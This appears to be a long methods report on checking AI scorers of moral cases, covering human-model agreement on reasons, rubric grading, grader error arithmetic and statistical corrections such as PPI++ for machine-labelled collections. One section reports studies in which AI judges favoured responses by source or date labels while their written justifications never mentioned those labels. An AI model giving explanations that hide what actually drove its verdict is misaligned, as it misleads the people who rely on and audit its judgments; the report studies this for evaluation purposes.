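Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people's reasons with models' reasons directly. They took 500 items from ETHICS, the benchmark whose labels philosophers had disputed, 100 from each of its five categories. They left out items that a reader could settle from factual plausibility or surface wording, so the results come from a filtered set.

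Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Seven models also judged each item, including three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four smaller open models from the Gemma family. In three of the categories, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list. For commonsense cases, they could choose any of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. For deontology cases, which ask whether an excuse gets someone out of a duty, they first classified the excuse as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, and could then add principles from the same list.

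The frontier models matched the majority's verdict on 88 to 89 percent of items, and the open models on 79 to 86 percent. Their reasons matched much less well. For lists of principles, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a person ticks harm and promise-keeping and a model ticks harm and respect, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33. For questions with a single answer, the researchers counted how often two answers were the same.

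| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, principles (overlap) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Deontology, principles (overlap) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Deontology, type of excuse (same answer) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice, reason (same answer) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

In every row, a person and a model match 83 to 89 percent as well as two people do, so most of the mismatch behind the low overlaps of 0.350 and 0.235 is what one would expect from any two judges. A cruel lie, for example, is both harmful and dishonest, so one rater may tick harm and another dishonesty. The gap for deontology principles is only 0.03, which could be chance with 100 items in the category. The person-and-model figures pool all seven models, so they don't show how well the three frontier models did on their own.

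The better evidence is that the models' choices lean in one direction. People most often described an excuse as "irrelevant", at 37.9 percent of their choices, while the models most often chose "morally wrong", at 57.0 percent for the frontier models and 55.8 percent for the open ones. People therefore chose "morally wrong" at most 37.9 percent of the time, at least 17.9 points less often than the models did. Ordinary disagreement among raters doesn't explain a gap that large, because it would leave the totals roughly equal, although five people with a similar Central European background may have leanings of their own.

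There were smaller differences elsewhere. In deontology cases, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle (26.9 percent), and the models cited it far less. In commonsense cases, the frontier models cited respect more often than people did (25.7 percent compared with 18.4 percent).

### The stolen car at the toll booth

In one item, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver answers "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people labeled it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, while every model labeled it morally wrong.

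Checking the reasons behind a score could matter if, for example, one scorer judges only whether an excuse is relevant to the toll and another rejects an excuse only if it mentions a crime.

| Driver's excuse | Scorer that judges relevance | Scorer that reacts to crime |
|---|---|---|
| "I stole this car" | rejects | rejects |
| "I borrowed this car from my sister" | rejects | accepts |
| "They suspended the toll today" | accepts | accepts |
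| "They suspended the toll today, and I stole this car" | accepts | rejects |

If a checked sample contained only the plain theft and the plain suspension, both scorers would get perfect marks even though they disagree about the other two excuses.

It isn't clear that the real models resemble the scorer that reacts to crime. In another item, someone says they needn't walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. All three people called this irrelevant, but several models rejected it as "morally wrong", although nobody in the story has committed a crime. Machidon and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to treat weak excuses as moral breaches. A more mundane explanation is that some models took "morally wrong" to mean "a bad excuse". In that case the models misread the form, and their verdicts on new excuses might be fine. Testing them on excuses like the invented ones above would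 help to show which explanation is right.

Sometimes a difference in reasons does seem to affect the verdict. In one case, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer after selling him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable and chose "deserved". The frontier models rejected the claim, apparently because it didn't rest on a more formal entitlement.

A team can't judge a scorer's reasons by its verdicts. Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority almost equally often (88.9 and 88.7 percent), but Gemini's mix of reasons was much further from the human mix.

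### Scoring reasons against written criteria

A fixed list of principles is quick to fill in, but it can't record whether an explanation mentions the two children in the tuition case or weighs them sensibly. *MoReBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark with more specific criteria. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. Each dilemma has 20 to 49 criteria, and a second expert reviewed each set.

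A criterion describes one thing that good reasoning about the dilemma should contain or avoid. Each criterion has a nonzero weight, from −3 for something critically harmful to +3 for something critically important. A language model, the grader, is given the reasoning and outputs yes or no for each criterion.

In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition can press on to collect data that might help treat oxygen deprivation, or turn back because a climber named Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. Among the 20 criteria, noting that Alex's symptoms could signal danger for the others has a weight of +3, and recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague has a weight of −3.

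The experts wrote criteria that should fit most good answers, whichever option they favour. To test this, other experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 dilemmas, with high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. The difference is not significant, though a test on 30 dilemmas could miss a small bias. Both averages are lower than the 0.70 that the best model's reasoning earned across 500 dilemmas. An essay that argues for one conclusion may mention fewer considerations than a model's answer that lists as many as possible, so the score probably rewards coverage as well as quality. The benchmark has a second version that corrects for length.

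At this rate, the 13,576 cases in the Moral Decision Dataset would need about 312,000 criteria. Writing criteria for individual cases is therefore more practical for a checked sample than for a whole collection.

### How good the grader is

The researchers tested the grader on three models' answers to 100 random dilemmas, which gave 7,176 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Two experts judged every pair, and the researchers picked one expert's judgment at random as the reference. They measured the match with *macro-F1*. F1 for a single label, such as "met", is:

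F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + times the grader wrongly gave the label + times it missed the label)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met". Suppose an expert marks 60 of 100 criteria as met, and the grader agrees on 50 of those and on 28 of the other 40. The grader's F1 is 100/122 = 0.82 for "met" and 56/78 = 0.72 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.77. A grader that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of 0.375, because its F1 for "not met" would be 0.

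The chosen grader, GPT-oss-120b, had an overall macro-F1 of 77.18 percent. As a cautious estimate, the researchers used its lowest result across five subgroups, 76.29 percent. A score like this can mean that more than a fifth of the yes-or-no answers differ from the expert's. GPT-5 did slightly better, with a lowest subgroup result of 77.46 percent, but it cost $156 to run on the test, compared with $1.91 for GPT-oss-120b.

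The experts also disagree with each other, so not every mismatch is a grader error. When the researchers scored one expert against the other in the same way, macro-F1 was 74.94 percent, lower than the grader's. This suggests that the grader is about as good as a second expert and that many criteria are less clear-cut than intended. But the paper also reports a kappa of 0.75 between the experts. For two people who answer "met" about equally often, a macro-F1 of 75 percent corresponds to a kappa of about 0.50, so it is hard to see how both figures can be right.

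### When errors add up and when they cancel

An answer's score on a dilemma is the share of the total weight it earns. It earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids. The published scores fit this description, though the formula printed in the paper doesn't quite. The expedition's weights add up to 51, ignoring their signs. Suppose an answer truly earns 36 of these.

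| Grader's mistakes | Weight credited | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 71 |
| Overlooks one met criterion with weight 3 | 33 | 65 |
| Credits one unmet criterion with weight 3 | 39 | 76 |
| Makes both of these mistakes | 36 | 71 |
| Credits four unmet criteria with weights 3, 3, 2 and 2 | 46 | 90 |

A total score can be correct even when two of the judgments behind it are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. Four errors in the same direction can make a decent answer score as excellent. A team that wants to know why a scorer failed needs to check its judgment on each criterion.

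Errors that favour neither "met" nor "not met" still don't cancel completely. Suppose the grader is wrong on one criterion in five, whether or not the answer earned it. On average, it takes away a fifth of the 36 points earned and adds a fifth of the 15 not earned, so the expected score falls from 71 to 62. The score for this one dilemma would typically vary by about 9 points around that average. Averaging over 500 similar dilemmas would reduce that variation to less than half a point, but the 9-point drop would remain.

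Such errors also make good and bad reasoning look more alike. Two models that truly earn 70 and 60 percent of the weight would appear to earn 62 and 56 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 because the errors multiply it by the grader's Youden's J, which is 0.6.

### Labelling the moral theory behind a reason

Aijaz and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 score cases by which moral theory the explanation relies on. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) applies similar scoring to individual steps of reasoning. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps, and GPT-oss-120b divided 100 points among five theories for each of 14,384 steps. The main theory changed from one step to the next more than half the time.

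Three trained research assistants checked a sample. Each assessed 30 items per task, of which 20 were the same for all three, so the three tasks each covered about 50 different items. In one task they divided the 100 points themselves. The researchers compared the two divisions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the divisions have no theory in common:

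cosine = Σ(machine points × human points) ÷ √[ Σ(machine points)² × Σ(human points)² ]

The average was 0.859, which sounds high. But the machine usually spread its points widely, giving its top theory a median of only 35, and wide spreads resemble each other whatever their order. Take an invented machine label of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5:

| Human division | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 25, 35, 20, 15, 5 (top two swapped) | 0.96 |
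| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 (no theory preferred) | 0.89 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 (same top theory, no others) | 0.70 |
| 5, 15, 20, 25, 35 (order reversed) | 0.60 |

Someone who gave every theory 20 points without reading the step would score above the study's average on this label, so the 0.859 is hard to interpret without the score an even split would have earned on the same items. A team could also report how often the person and the machine chose the same top theory.

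In another task, the assistants judged whether the move from one theory to the next made sense, and they approved it in 85 of 90 judgments (94.4 percent). The form told them which theories the machine had detected, so they were reviewing an answer they could already see and may have been anchored by it. Their approval is some evidence that the reasoning is coherent, but much weaker evidence that the theory labels are right.

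The human check also doesn't validate the machine's judgments of the same question. GPT-oss-120b rated how well justified the moves were, and its scores averaged about 0.19 out of 1 per reasoning sequence. Sequences with no change of theory automatically got 1, and they made up 16 to 18 percent of the total. Without them, the average is only 0.01 to 0.03. The machine approved almost none of the moves, although people approved nearly every move they saw. Huang and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that most moves lack explicit justification, but a grader that is far too strict would produce the same result.

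### Whether the stated reasons produced the score

Even if a scorer's explanation passes a perfect check, it may not describe what produced the score, because it is more text from the same model. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found none that tested whether a model's justifications were the actual basis for its verdicts. They argue that a justification is valuable only if the model would treat the same considerations as binding in similar cases.

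*The Silent Judge* (2025) gives direct evidence for the objection. Language models chose the better of two responses, each labelled with a supposed source or date. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the responses, and measured how often the verdict changed and how often the justification mentioned the label as a reason. The models consistently favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950), and supposedly human responses over those labelled as a model's, but their justifications never mentioned the labels.

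Leaving a label out of an explanation is a fault only if the label affected the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which uses the same two measures, expects a faithful judge to acknowledge labels "when relevant". Even if swapping the label changes some verdicts, many may stay the same, so the changes don't prove that every explanation is false. But a reader who sees only the explanations can't tell which ones omit a label that affected the verdict.

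Asking for the reasons first might help. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, 2026) tests a procedure in which the model must commit to its evidence before it scores and ranks the responses. This makes it harder to choose a winner and then look for arguments, though a label could still influence which evidence the model picks. Reading a model's intermediate reasoning instead of its final explanation doesn't remove the problem either, because some companies show only a summary of that reasoning. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a shorter account of the benchmark from Scale AI, warns that such summaries can hide illogical thinking.

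Checking stated reasons is still useful because some faults are visible whatever caused the score. For example, an explanation may contradict the case description, or it may give a reason that is true but irrelevant. An irrelevant reason doesn't support the verdict, so anyone who uses it to defend the score is making a bad argument. Machidon and colleagues take this limited view, treating reasons as grounds people can inspect and contest, not as a record of how the model works.

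A stated reason also implies a prediction. If a scorer calls an act wrong because it broke a promise, removing the promise should change the score, unless something else in the case is enough to condemn the act. If the score stays the same, the broken promise probably wasn't the reason for it.

The objection applies more strongly to one of the Moral Decision Dataset's two verdicts, the label that the language model writes directly, such as "morally wrong". The features the model lists beside that label may not have influenced it. The other verdict is a number that a formula calculates from the model's feature scores. A rater can trace that number back to the scores but can't see why the model gave them.

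## Correcting overall figures with a checked sample

Many people who use a scored collection want only an overall figure, such as the share of acts that were wrong. A team can correct that figure, even when many of the scores are mistaken, if it has human labels for a random sample of the cases.

For example, suppose the 500 cases in the invented check came from the 13,576 in the Moral Decision Dataset, and the scorer marks 18 percent of the whole collection, about 2,440 cases, as violations. It would then also mark about 18 percent of the 13,076 cases that nobody read.

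### Why the raw share is biased

The marked cases are a mixture of violations that the scorer caught and other cases that it marked by mistake. The formula used earlier to compare two forums gives their share, with θ as the true share of violations:

marked share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = 0.10 + 0.70θ

With its sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, this scorer would mark 10 percent of cases as violations in a collection that had none, and 80 percent in a collection where every case was a violation. Its raw share is right only when exactly a third of the cases are violations. The raw share is too high when violations are rarer than that, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when they are more common.

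The size and direction of the bias depend on the scorer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The raw share from this scorer is too high whenever the true share is below 75 percent.

Scoring more cases by machine narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct systematic scoring errors. The raters found violations in 10 percent of the sample, while the raw share across 13,576 machine scores was 18 percent, with a usual 95 percent margin of only 0.6 percentage points.

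### Three corrections

One correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for θ:

θ = (marked share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the collection, this gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.114, or 11.4 percent. The denominator, Youden's J, is small when the scorer is weak, which makes the result unstable. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the marked share becomes an error of ten percentage points in the estimate.

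*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty of this estimator and the alternatives. Here the 95 percent margin of error is 4.1 points. If the team knew the scorer's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the margin would be 0.9 points. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from estimating these rates from the 500 checked cases, especially the false-alarm rate.

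Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the machine's share more directly, by subtracting the scorer's average error in the checked sample. The scorer marked 17 percent of the sample as violations and the raters marked 10 percent, so the scorer overcounted by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from the machine's share of 18 percent gives 11.0 percent, with a margin of 2.9 points.

PPI++ is a refinement that gives the machine's scores only as much weight as they have earned:

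estimate = raters' share in the sample + weight × (marked share of unread cases − marked share of the sample)

The second part adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the unread cases. The scorer marked 17 percent of the sample but 18 percent of the unread cases, so the sample probably contained slightly too few violations. Of the 85 marked cases in the sample, 40 were violations (47.1 percent), and of the 415 unmarked cases, 10 were (2.4 percent). Replacing an unmarked case with a marked one therefore adds about 0.45 violations on average. This figure equals the covariance of marks and labels (0.063) divided by the variance of the marks (0.141). PPI++ divides it by 1 + 500/13,076, because the unread cases are a finite sample too, which gives a weight of 0.43. The estimate is the sample's 10 percent plus 0.43 times the 1-point difference in marking rates, or 10.4 percent.

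The other methods use the same formula with different weights. The weight is 0 when using human labels alone and 1 for plain PPI. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator uses a weight of 1/J, which is 1.43 here.

| Method | Weight | Estimated share | 95% margin | Violations in the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 10.0% | ±2.6 points | 1,000 to 1,710 |
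| PPI++ | 0.43 | 10.4% | ±2.2 points | 1,120 to 1,710 |
| PPI | 1 | 11.0% | ±2.9 points | 1,100 to 1,890 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.43 | 11.4% | ±4.1 points | 1,000 to 2,100 |

The four estimates are compatible with one another, and none is compatible with the raw 18 percent. PPI++ has the smallest margin. At least the order of the last two rows holds beyond this example. Chen and colleagues prove that, with yes-or-no labels and large samples, plain PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen.

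Rogan-Gladen's weight of 1.43 would suit unread cases from another forum where violations were more common but the scorer's error rates were the same. Each additional violation would then produce 0.70 additional marks on average, so each additional mark would represent 1.43 additional violations. When the sample and the unread cases come from the same collection, a one-point difference in marks is probably due to chance, and the weight exaggerates it.

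Survey statisticians have used these methods for decades under other names. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) equates plain PPI with the older difference estimator. PPI++, when used to estimate an average, is what survey textbooks call the generalised regression estimator.

These methods also work for average numeric scores. A scorer that always gives 0.2 less than the raters would be ideal for PPI, because its error never varies. Even a small sample would then show exactly how much to add to the average.

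### Why plain PPI can lose to human labels alone

In the table, the team would have done better to use the human labels alone than plain PPI. PPI estimates the share of cases the machine marks as violations very precisely, but it must also estimate the machine's average error from the same 500 hand-checked cases. That is harder here than estimating the share of violations directly, because the error (machine mark minus human label) has a variance of 0.105, compared with 0.090 for the human label. The machine made 55 errors in the sample, 45 false alarms and 10 misses, while there were only 50 violations.

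*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for plain PPI to beat human labels alone. In terms of the weights above, it does so only if the best weight is more than 0.5. A weight of 0.43 falls just short. If half of the cases were violations and the scorer had the same sensitivity and specificity, PPI would easily do better, with a margin of error of 3.5 points compared with 4.4 for the human labels. Plain PPI is therefore a poor choice for rare violations unless the scorer raises very few false alarms.

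*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports the same weakness. In a repeat of its deforestation analysis with a deliberately poor predictor, PPI needed 40 human-checked data points to detect an effect that the standard method detected with 35. In a test on proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled data points, PPI needed 869 labels and the standard method needed 652. A shortage of unlabelled data shouldn't be a problem in a collection with 13,076 unread cases and a few hundred labels.

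### Showing that a share is below a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to show that violations are rarer than some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this, intended for the failure rate of an AI model. The test calculates the share of cases the scorer would be expected to mark as violations if the true rate were exactly at the limit, then lowers that share to allow for uncertainty about the scorer's error rates. The claim passes only if the scorer marks a smaller share than this. They tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and AI safety data, which are closer to moral cases than most data in this literature.

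With a 5 percent risk of a false pass, this test would let the team claim that fewer than about 15 percent of the collection's cases are violations. The 500 human labels alone would support a limit of about 12.5 percent. Like Rogan-Gladen, the test does worse because it relies on estimated error rates. Feng and colleagues describe a large gap between every practical method they compared and an ideal version that uses the exact rates. They accept somewhat less power than PPI because their method shows users how good the scorer is, and they derive how good the scorer must be for the method to beat human labels alone.

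### How many human labels a scorer can save

PPI++ reduced the margin from 2.6 to 2.2 points. To get the same precision from human labels alone, the team would have needed about 715 labels instead of 500, so the 13,076 machine scores replaced about 215 human labels. With three raters each spending five minutes on a case, that saves about 54 hours of work.

More machine scores would hardly help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that there is a ceiling. Let ρ be the correlation between the machine's marks and the human labels. Even with unlimited machine scores, no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the human labels by:

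1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

In the 500-case table ρ² is 0.31, so the ceiling is 1.45, and PPI++ already achieves 1.43.

Their main result concerns a common use of machine scoring, in which one AI model judges another's answers. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half. The multiplier is then at most 2, so correction can't save more than half of the human labels.

A rough version of the argument uses violations instead of a model's wrong answers. Suppose 50 of 500 cases are violations and the scorer makes 50 errors. Its marks are most informative when it catches every violation and all 50 errors are false alarms. It then marks 100 cases as violations, half of them wrongly, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a multiplier of 1.8.

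The proof assumes that the labels and marks are yes-or-no, the human-checked cases are a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased. It also assumes that the scorer agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

This last condition applies directly when a team measures how often a new chatbot gives acceptable moral advice. For example, the bound holds if raters accept 92 percent of the chatbot's answers and the scorer agrees with the raters 88 percent of the time. A collection of Reddit posts has no model to evaluate, but the algebra still works if the share of cases with the more common label replaces the model's accuracy. The bound then holds whenever the scorer agrees with raters no more often than a program that always gives the more common verdict. The scorer in the 500-case table meets this condition because it agrees with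 raters 89 percent of the time, while such a program would agree 90 percent of the time.

The condition fails if the scorer is very good or the verdicts are evenly split. A scorer with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 could have a multiplier of about 2.5 when 10 percent of cases are violations and about 5.3 when half are. The scorer from the 500-case table would reach only 1.98 even on an evenly split collection. Saving half the labels is therefore an optimistic target for a team with an ordinary scorer and rare violations.

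Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice than the bound allows. On general-knowledge questions and comparisons of chatbot answers, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, which suggests that a moral scorer's numeric scores may also contain useful information that its labels lose. Even with probabilities, the multiplier remained below 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. The bound also doesn't cover designs that sample some kinds of case more heavily than others, though dividing the questions by subject rarely raised the multiplier above 2.

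*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for ρ². A scorer is worth using in a correction if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The scorer in the example falls between these thresholds, at 0.31. Arawjo also warns that a scorer's close agreement with people is not a reason to skip the correction. In simulations with numeric scores, tests on raw machine scores produced the most false findings when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual conventions.

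*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for estimating how many human labels a study will need before it starts. In the running example, a margin of 2 points would require about 860 labels without the machine scores and about 610 with PPI++.

### When there are too few labels

PPI++ uses the checked sample to calculate how much weight to give the machine's scores, so a small sample can produce a bad weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the method can do worse than human labels alone when the sample is small. For example, if the machine's scores are unrelated to the human labels, the ideal weight is 0, but chance will almost always produce some other weight, which adds noise. Some descriptions of PPI++ say it is never worse than human labels alone without mentioning that this holds only in large samples.

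For data that follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between machine and human scores is greater than 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. The correlation has to exceed 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. The scorer in the example has a correlation of 0.56, so it would meet both thresholds, although yes-or-no labels follow a more complicated rule.

The reported margin of error can also be too small. The usual formula treats the weight as known in advance, so PPI++ always appears at least as precise as human labels alone, even when it is less precise. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 87 percent of the time. Splitting the sample reduces this problem. The team calculates a weight from each half, applies it to the other half, and averages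 the two estimates. However, splitting raises the correlation needed for PPI++ to improve on human labels alone, to 0.35 with 20 labels.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, estimated how often language models refuse requests, using small samples from more than 50,000 labelled answers. PPI++ did better than human labels alone on the data as a whole. It cut the error by about 30 percent for some models but increased it by up to 20 percent for others. It seemed to do worst where the machine's marks varied little, which happens when a scorer flags very few cases, so collections of moral cases with rare violations are likely to have this problem. Where PPI++ failed, a version that shrinks the weight towards 0 did about 10 percent better than human labels alone.

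Eyre and Madras note that earlier studies of PPI used at least 50 labels, and usually more than 200. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15, but even 15 is far too few when violations are rare. If 10 percent of cases are violations, about a fifth of random samples of 15 contain none. The human share and the weight are then both 0, and PPI++ gives an estimate of no violations, with a margin of 0. This would happen in about 3 percent of samples of 32, the size of the ethicists' check, or in 19 percent if only 5 percent of cases were violations. Rogan-Gladen can't be calculated for a sample without violations, because sensitivity is undefined.

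A team should count the violations in its sample as well as the total number of labels. If only 2 percent of cases are violations, 200 labels will include only about 4 violations.

### Reusing a correction

Measuring a scorer's error rates once and applying them to every new collection saves money on human labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimator allows this if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler tested what happens when they change.

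The test used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions in several subjects. Two other models judged whether each answer's reasoning, shown without the final choice, led to the right option. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth.

In biology, Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen. The next table shows estimates of this gap, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

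| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

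The raw scores already favoured the wrong model, and the reused correction made the mistake about two or three times as large. When two groups share the same error rates, Rogan-Gladen divides the raw gap between them by J, which can enlarge the gap but never reverse a wrong sign.

The judges' error rates differed greatly between the two models. Mistral Large accepted 99 percent of Qwen's sound reasoning but only 75 percent of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. PPI++ with separate samples at least ranked the two models correctly, but it overstated the gap between them, and one of its two intervals in the table does not contain the true value.

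Comparing the two models' values of J would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference could have been due to chance. The models were almost equally good at mathematics, with a true gap of 0.3 points, but the reused correction put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ was within about 1.2 points of the true gap.

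A comparison can also come out right by luck. In law, Mistral Large's raw scores put the two models' accuracy at 72 and 70 percent, when it was really 33 and 31 percent. Both figures were too high by almost the same amount, so the measured gap between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6.

The same arithmetic applies to a moral scorer, although exam questions can't show how much its error rates vary. Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.80 in a forum about workplaces and 0.50 in a forum about families, where the violations are subtler. Its specificity is 0.90 in both. If 10 percent of the workplace posts and 15 percent of the family posts are violations, the scorer will mark 17 percent of the workplace posts and 16 percent of the family posts as violations. Correcting both figures with the workplace error rates gives 10.0 percent for the workplace forum and 8.6 percent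 for the family forum, which wrongly ranks the family forum lower.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied a related kind of reuse. They took scorers that report a probability that an answer is correct, fitted an adjustment to these probabilities on one type of task, and applied it to another. The tasks included mathematics, programming and summarising, and most of the 13 scorers were small models. Adjustments carried over from another task had a harm rate of 34 percent, compared with 9 percent for a simpler adjustment fitted to 16 labels from the new task.

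They also prove that no method can guarantee well-calibrated probabilities on a new task without either labels from that task or assumptions about how the tasks are related. Two tasks can have identical texts and machine scores but different correct answers. The 16 labels were enough to adjust a single number in a formula, but would be too few to estimate the share of rare violations in a new forum.

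### When to check a new sample

A correction is valid only for the scorer that produced the marks and the population the checked cases came from. If either changes, the team has to recalculate the correction, but doing so doesn't always require new human labels.

| What changes | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The scorer's model, version, prompt, scale or threshold | Run the new scorer on the same checked cases and recalculate the correction |
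| The cases, for example new posts or another forum | Have raters label a random sample of the new cases |
| The question, from one overall share to a comparison between groups | Have raters label a random sample from each group |
| The definition of a violation, or the raters' instructions | Have raters label the checked cases again |

The first row has an exception if the team used the checked cases to choose the new prompt, because the scorer will probably look better on those cases than on the rest of the collection. Song and colleagues call this reuse double-dipping, and in their analysis of house prices it produced intervals that were too narrow. The team should keep separate cases for tuning and correction, or draw new ones for the correction.

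When violations are rare, checking a few new cases is usually not enough to confirm that the old error rates still apply. The sample will contain only a handful of violations, which leaves the sensitivity so uncertain that the team could miss a change large enough to reverse a comparison. Confirming the old correction takes enough labels to calculate a new one, so reusing the old one saves no labels.

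The new correction depends on a random sample as much as the old one does. If raters skip the long and tangled posts, the scorer's average error on the posts they read won't match its error on the rest. No formula in this section can detect this mismatch, and the figure from human labels alone will be wrong too.

### The individual scores stay as they were

Correcting the total doesn't change any of the 13,576 scores. PPI++ estimates that the collection contains about 1,420 violations, but the scorer still marks about 2,440 cases. If the rates in the sample hold for the rest, about 1,290 of those marks are false alarms, and the scorer missed about 270 violations. The correction subtracts the false alarms from the total and adds the missed violations, but it doesn't identify which cases they are.

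A corrected total is therefore enough for someone who reports how common violations are in the collection. It doesn't change the individual scores, so it doesn't help a person whose post the scorer wrongly marked, or a developer who trains another AI system on the scores, because that system will still learn from the false alarms and misses. It also doesn't correct the figure for any particular forum, since the scorer may overcount violations in one forum and undercount them in another.

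Adjusting every score, as Afrin and Shihab did, can make the probabilities more accurate on average. For example, an 80 percent probability that an act is wrong might become 47 percent. But the common adjustments leave the cases in the same order, so an innocent act ranked above a real violation stays above it until someone reads the case and corrects it.

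## Choosing which cases people should check

People have to read a random sample of cases to correct a total, but if they want to repair individual scores, they should read the cases whose scores are most likely to be wrong. Both tasks draw on the same limited reading time, and a sample that suits one can be almost useless for the other.

### Estimating errors and repairing them

Suppose 3,000 of the 13,576 cases have scores close to a verdict threshold, and the scorer gets 25 percent of them wrong. The other 10,576 cases are clear, and it gets 2 percent of those wrong. The collection then contains about 960 errors, or 7.1 percent of all cases. The team doesn't know these rates yet and can afford to check 500 cases. On average, it would get the following results:

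| How the team picks 500 cases | Near a threshold | Clear | Errors found | 95% margin for the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole collection | 110 | 390 | 35 | ±2.2 points |
| By each group's size and variability | 234 | 266 | 64 | ±1.8 points |
| Mostly near a threshold | 400 | 100 | 102 | ±2.3 points |
| Only near a threshold | 500 | 0 | 125 | no estimate |

Checking only the cases near a threshold finds the most errors but gives no information about the other 10,576. If the team reported the 25 percent error rate it found there as the rate for the whole collection, the figure would be more than three times the actual rate. If it instead checked 400 cases near a threshold and 100 clear ones, it would find nearly three times as many errors as with a simple random sample and estimate the overall error rate almost as precisely.

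Even 125 corrections would lower the error rate only from 7.1 to 6.2 percent. People would have to read all 3,000 cases near a threshold to correct the 750 errors among them. That would take 250 hours at five minutes a case and leave about 210 errors among the clear cases.

### Dividing the checks between groups

The split of 234 and 266 comes from a rule called Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of checks:

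checks in a group = all checks × (group size × spread) ÷ Σ(group size × spread)

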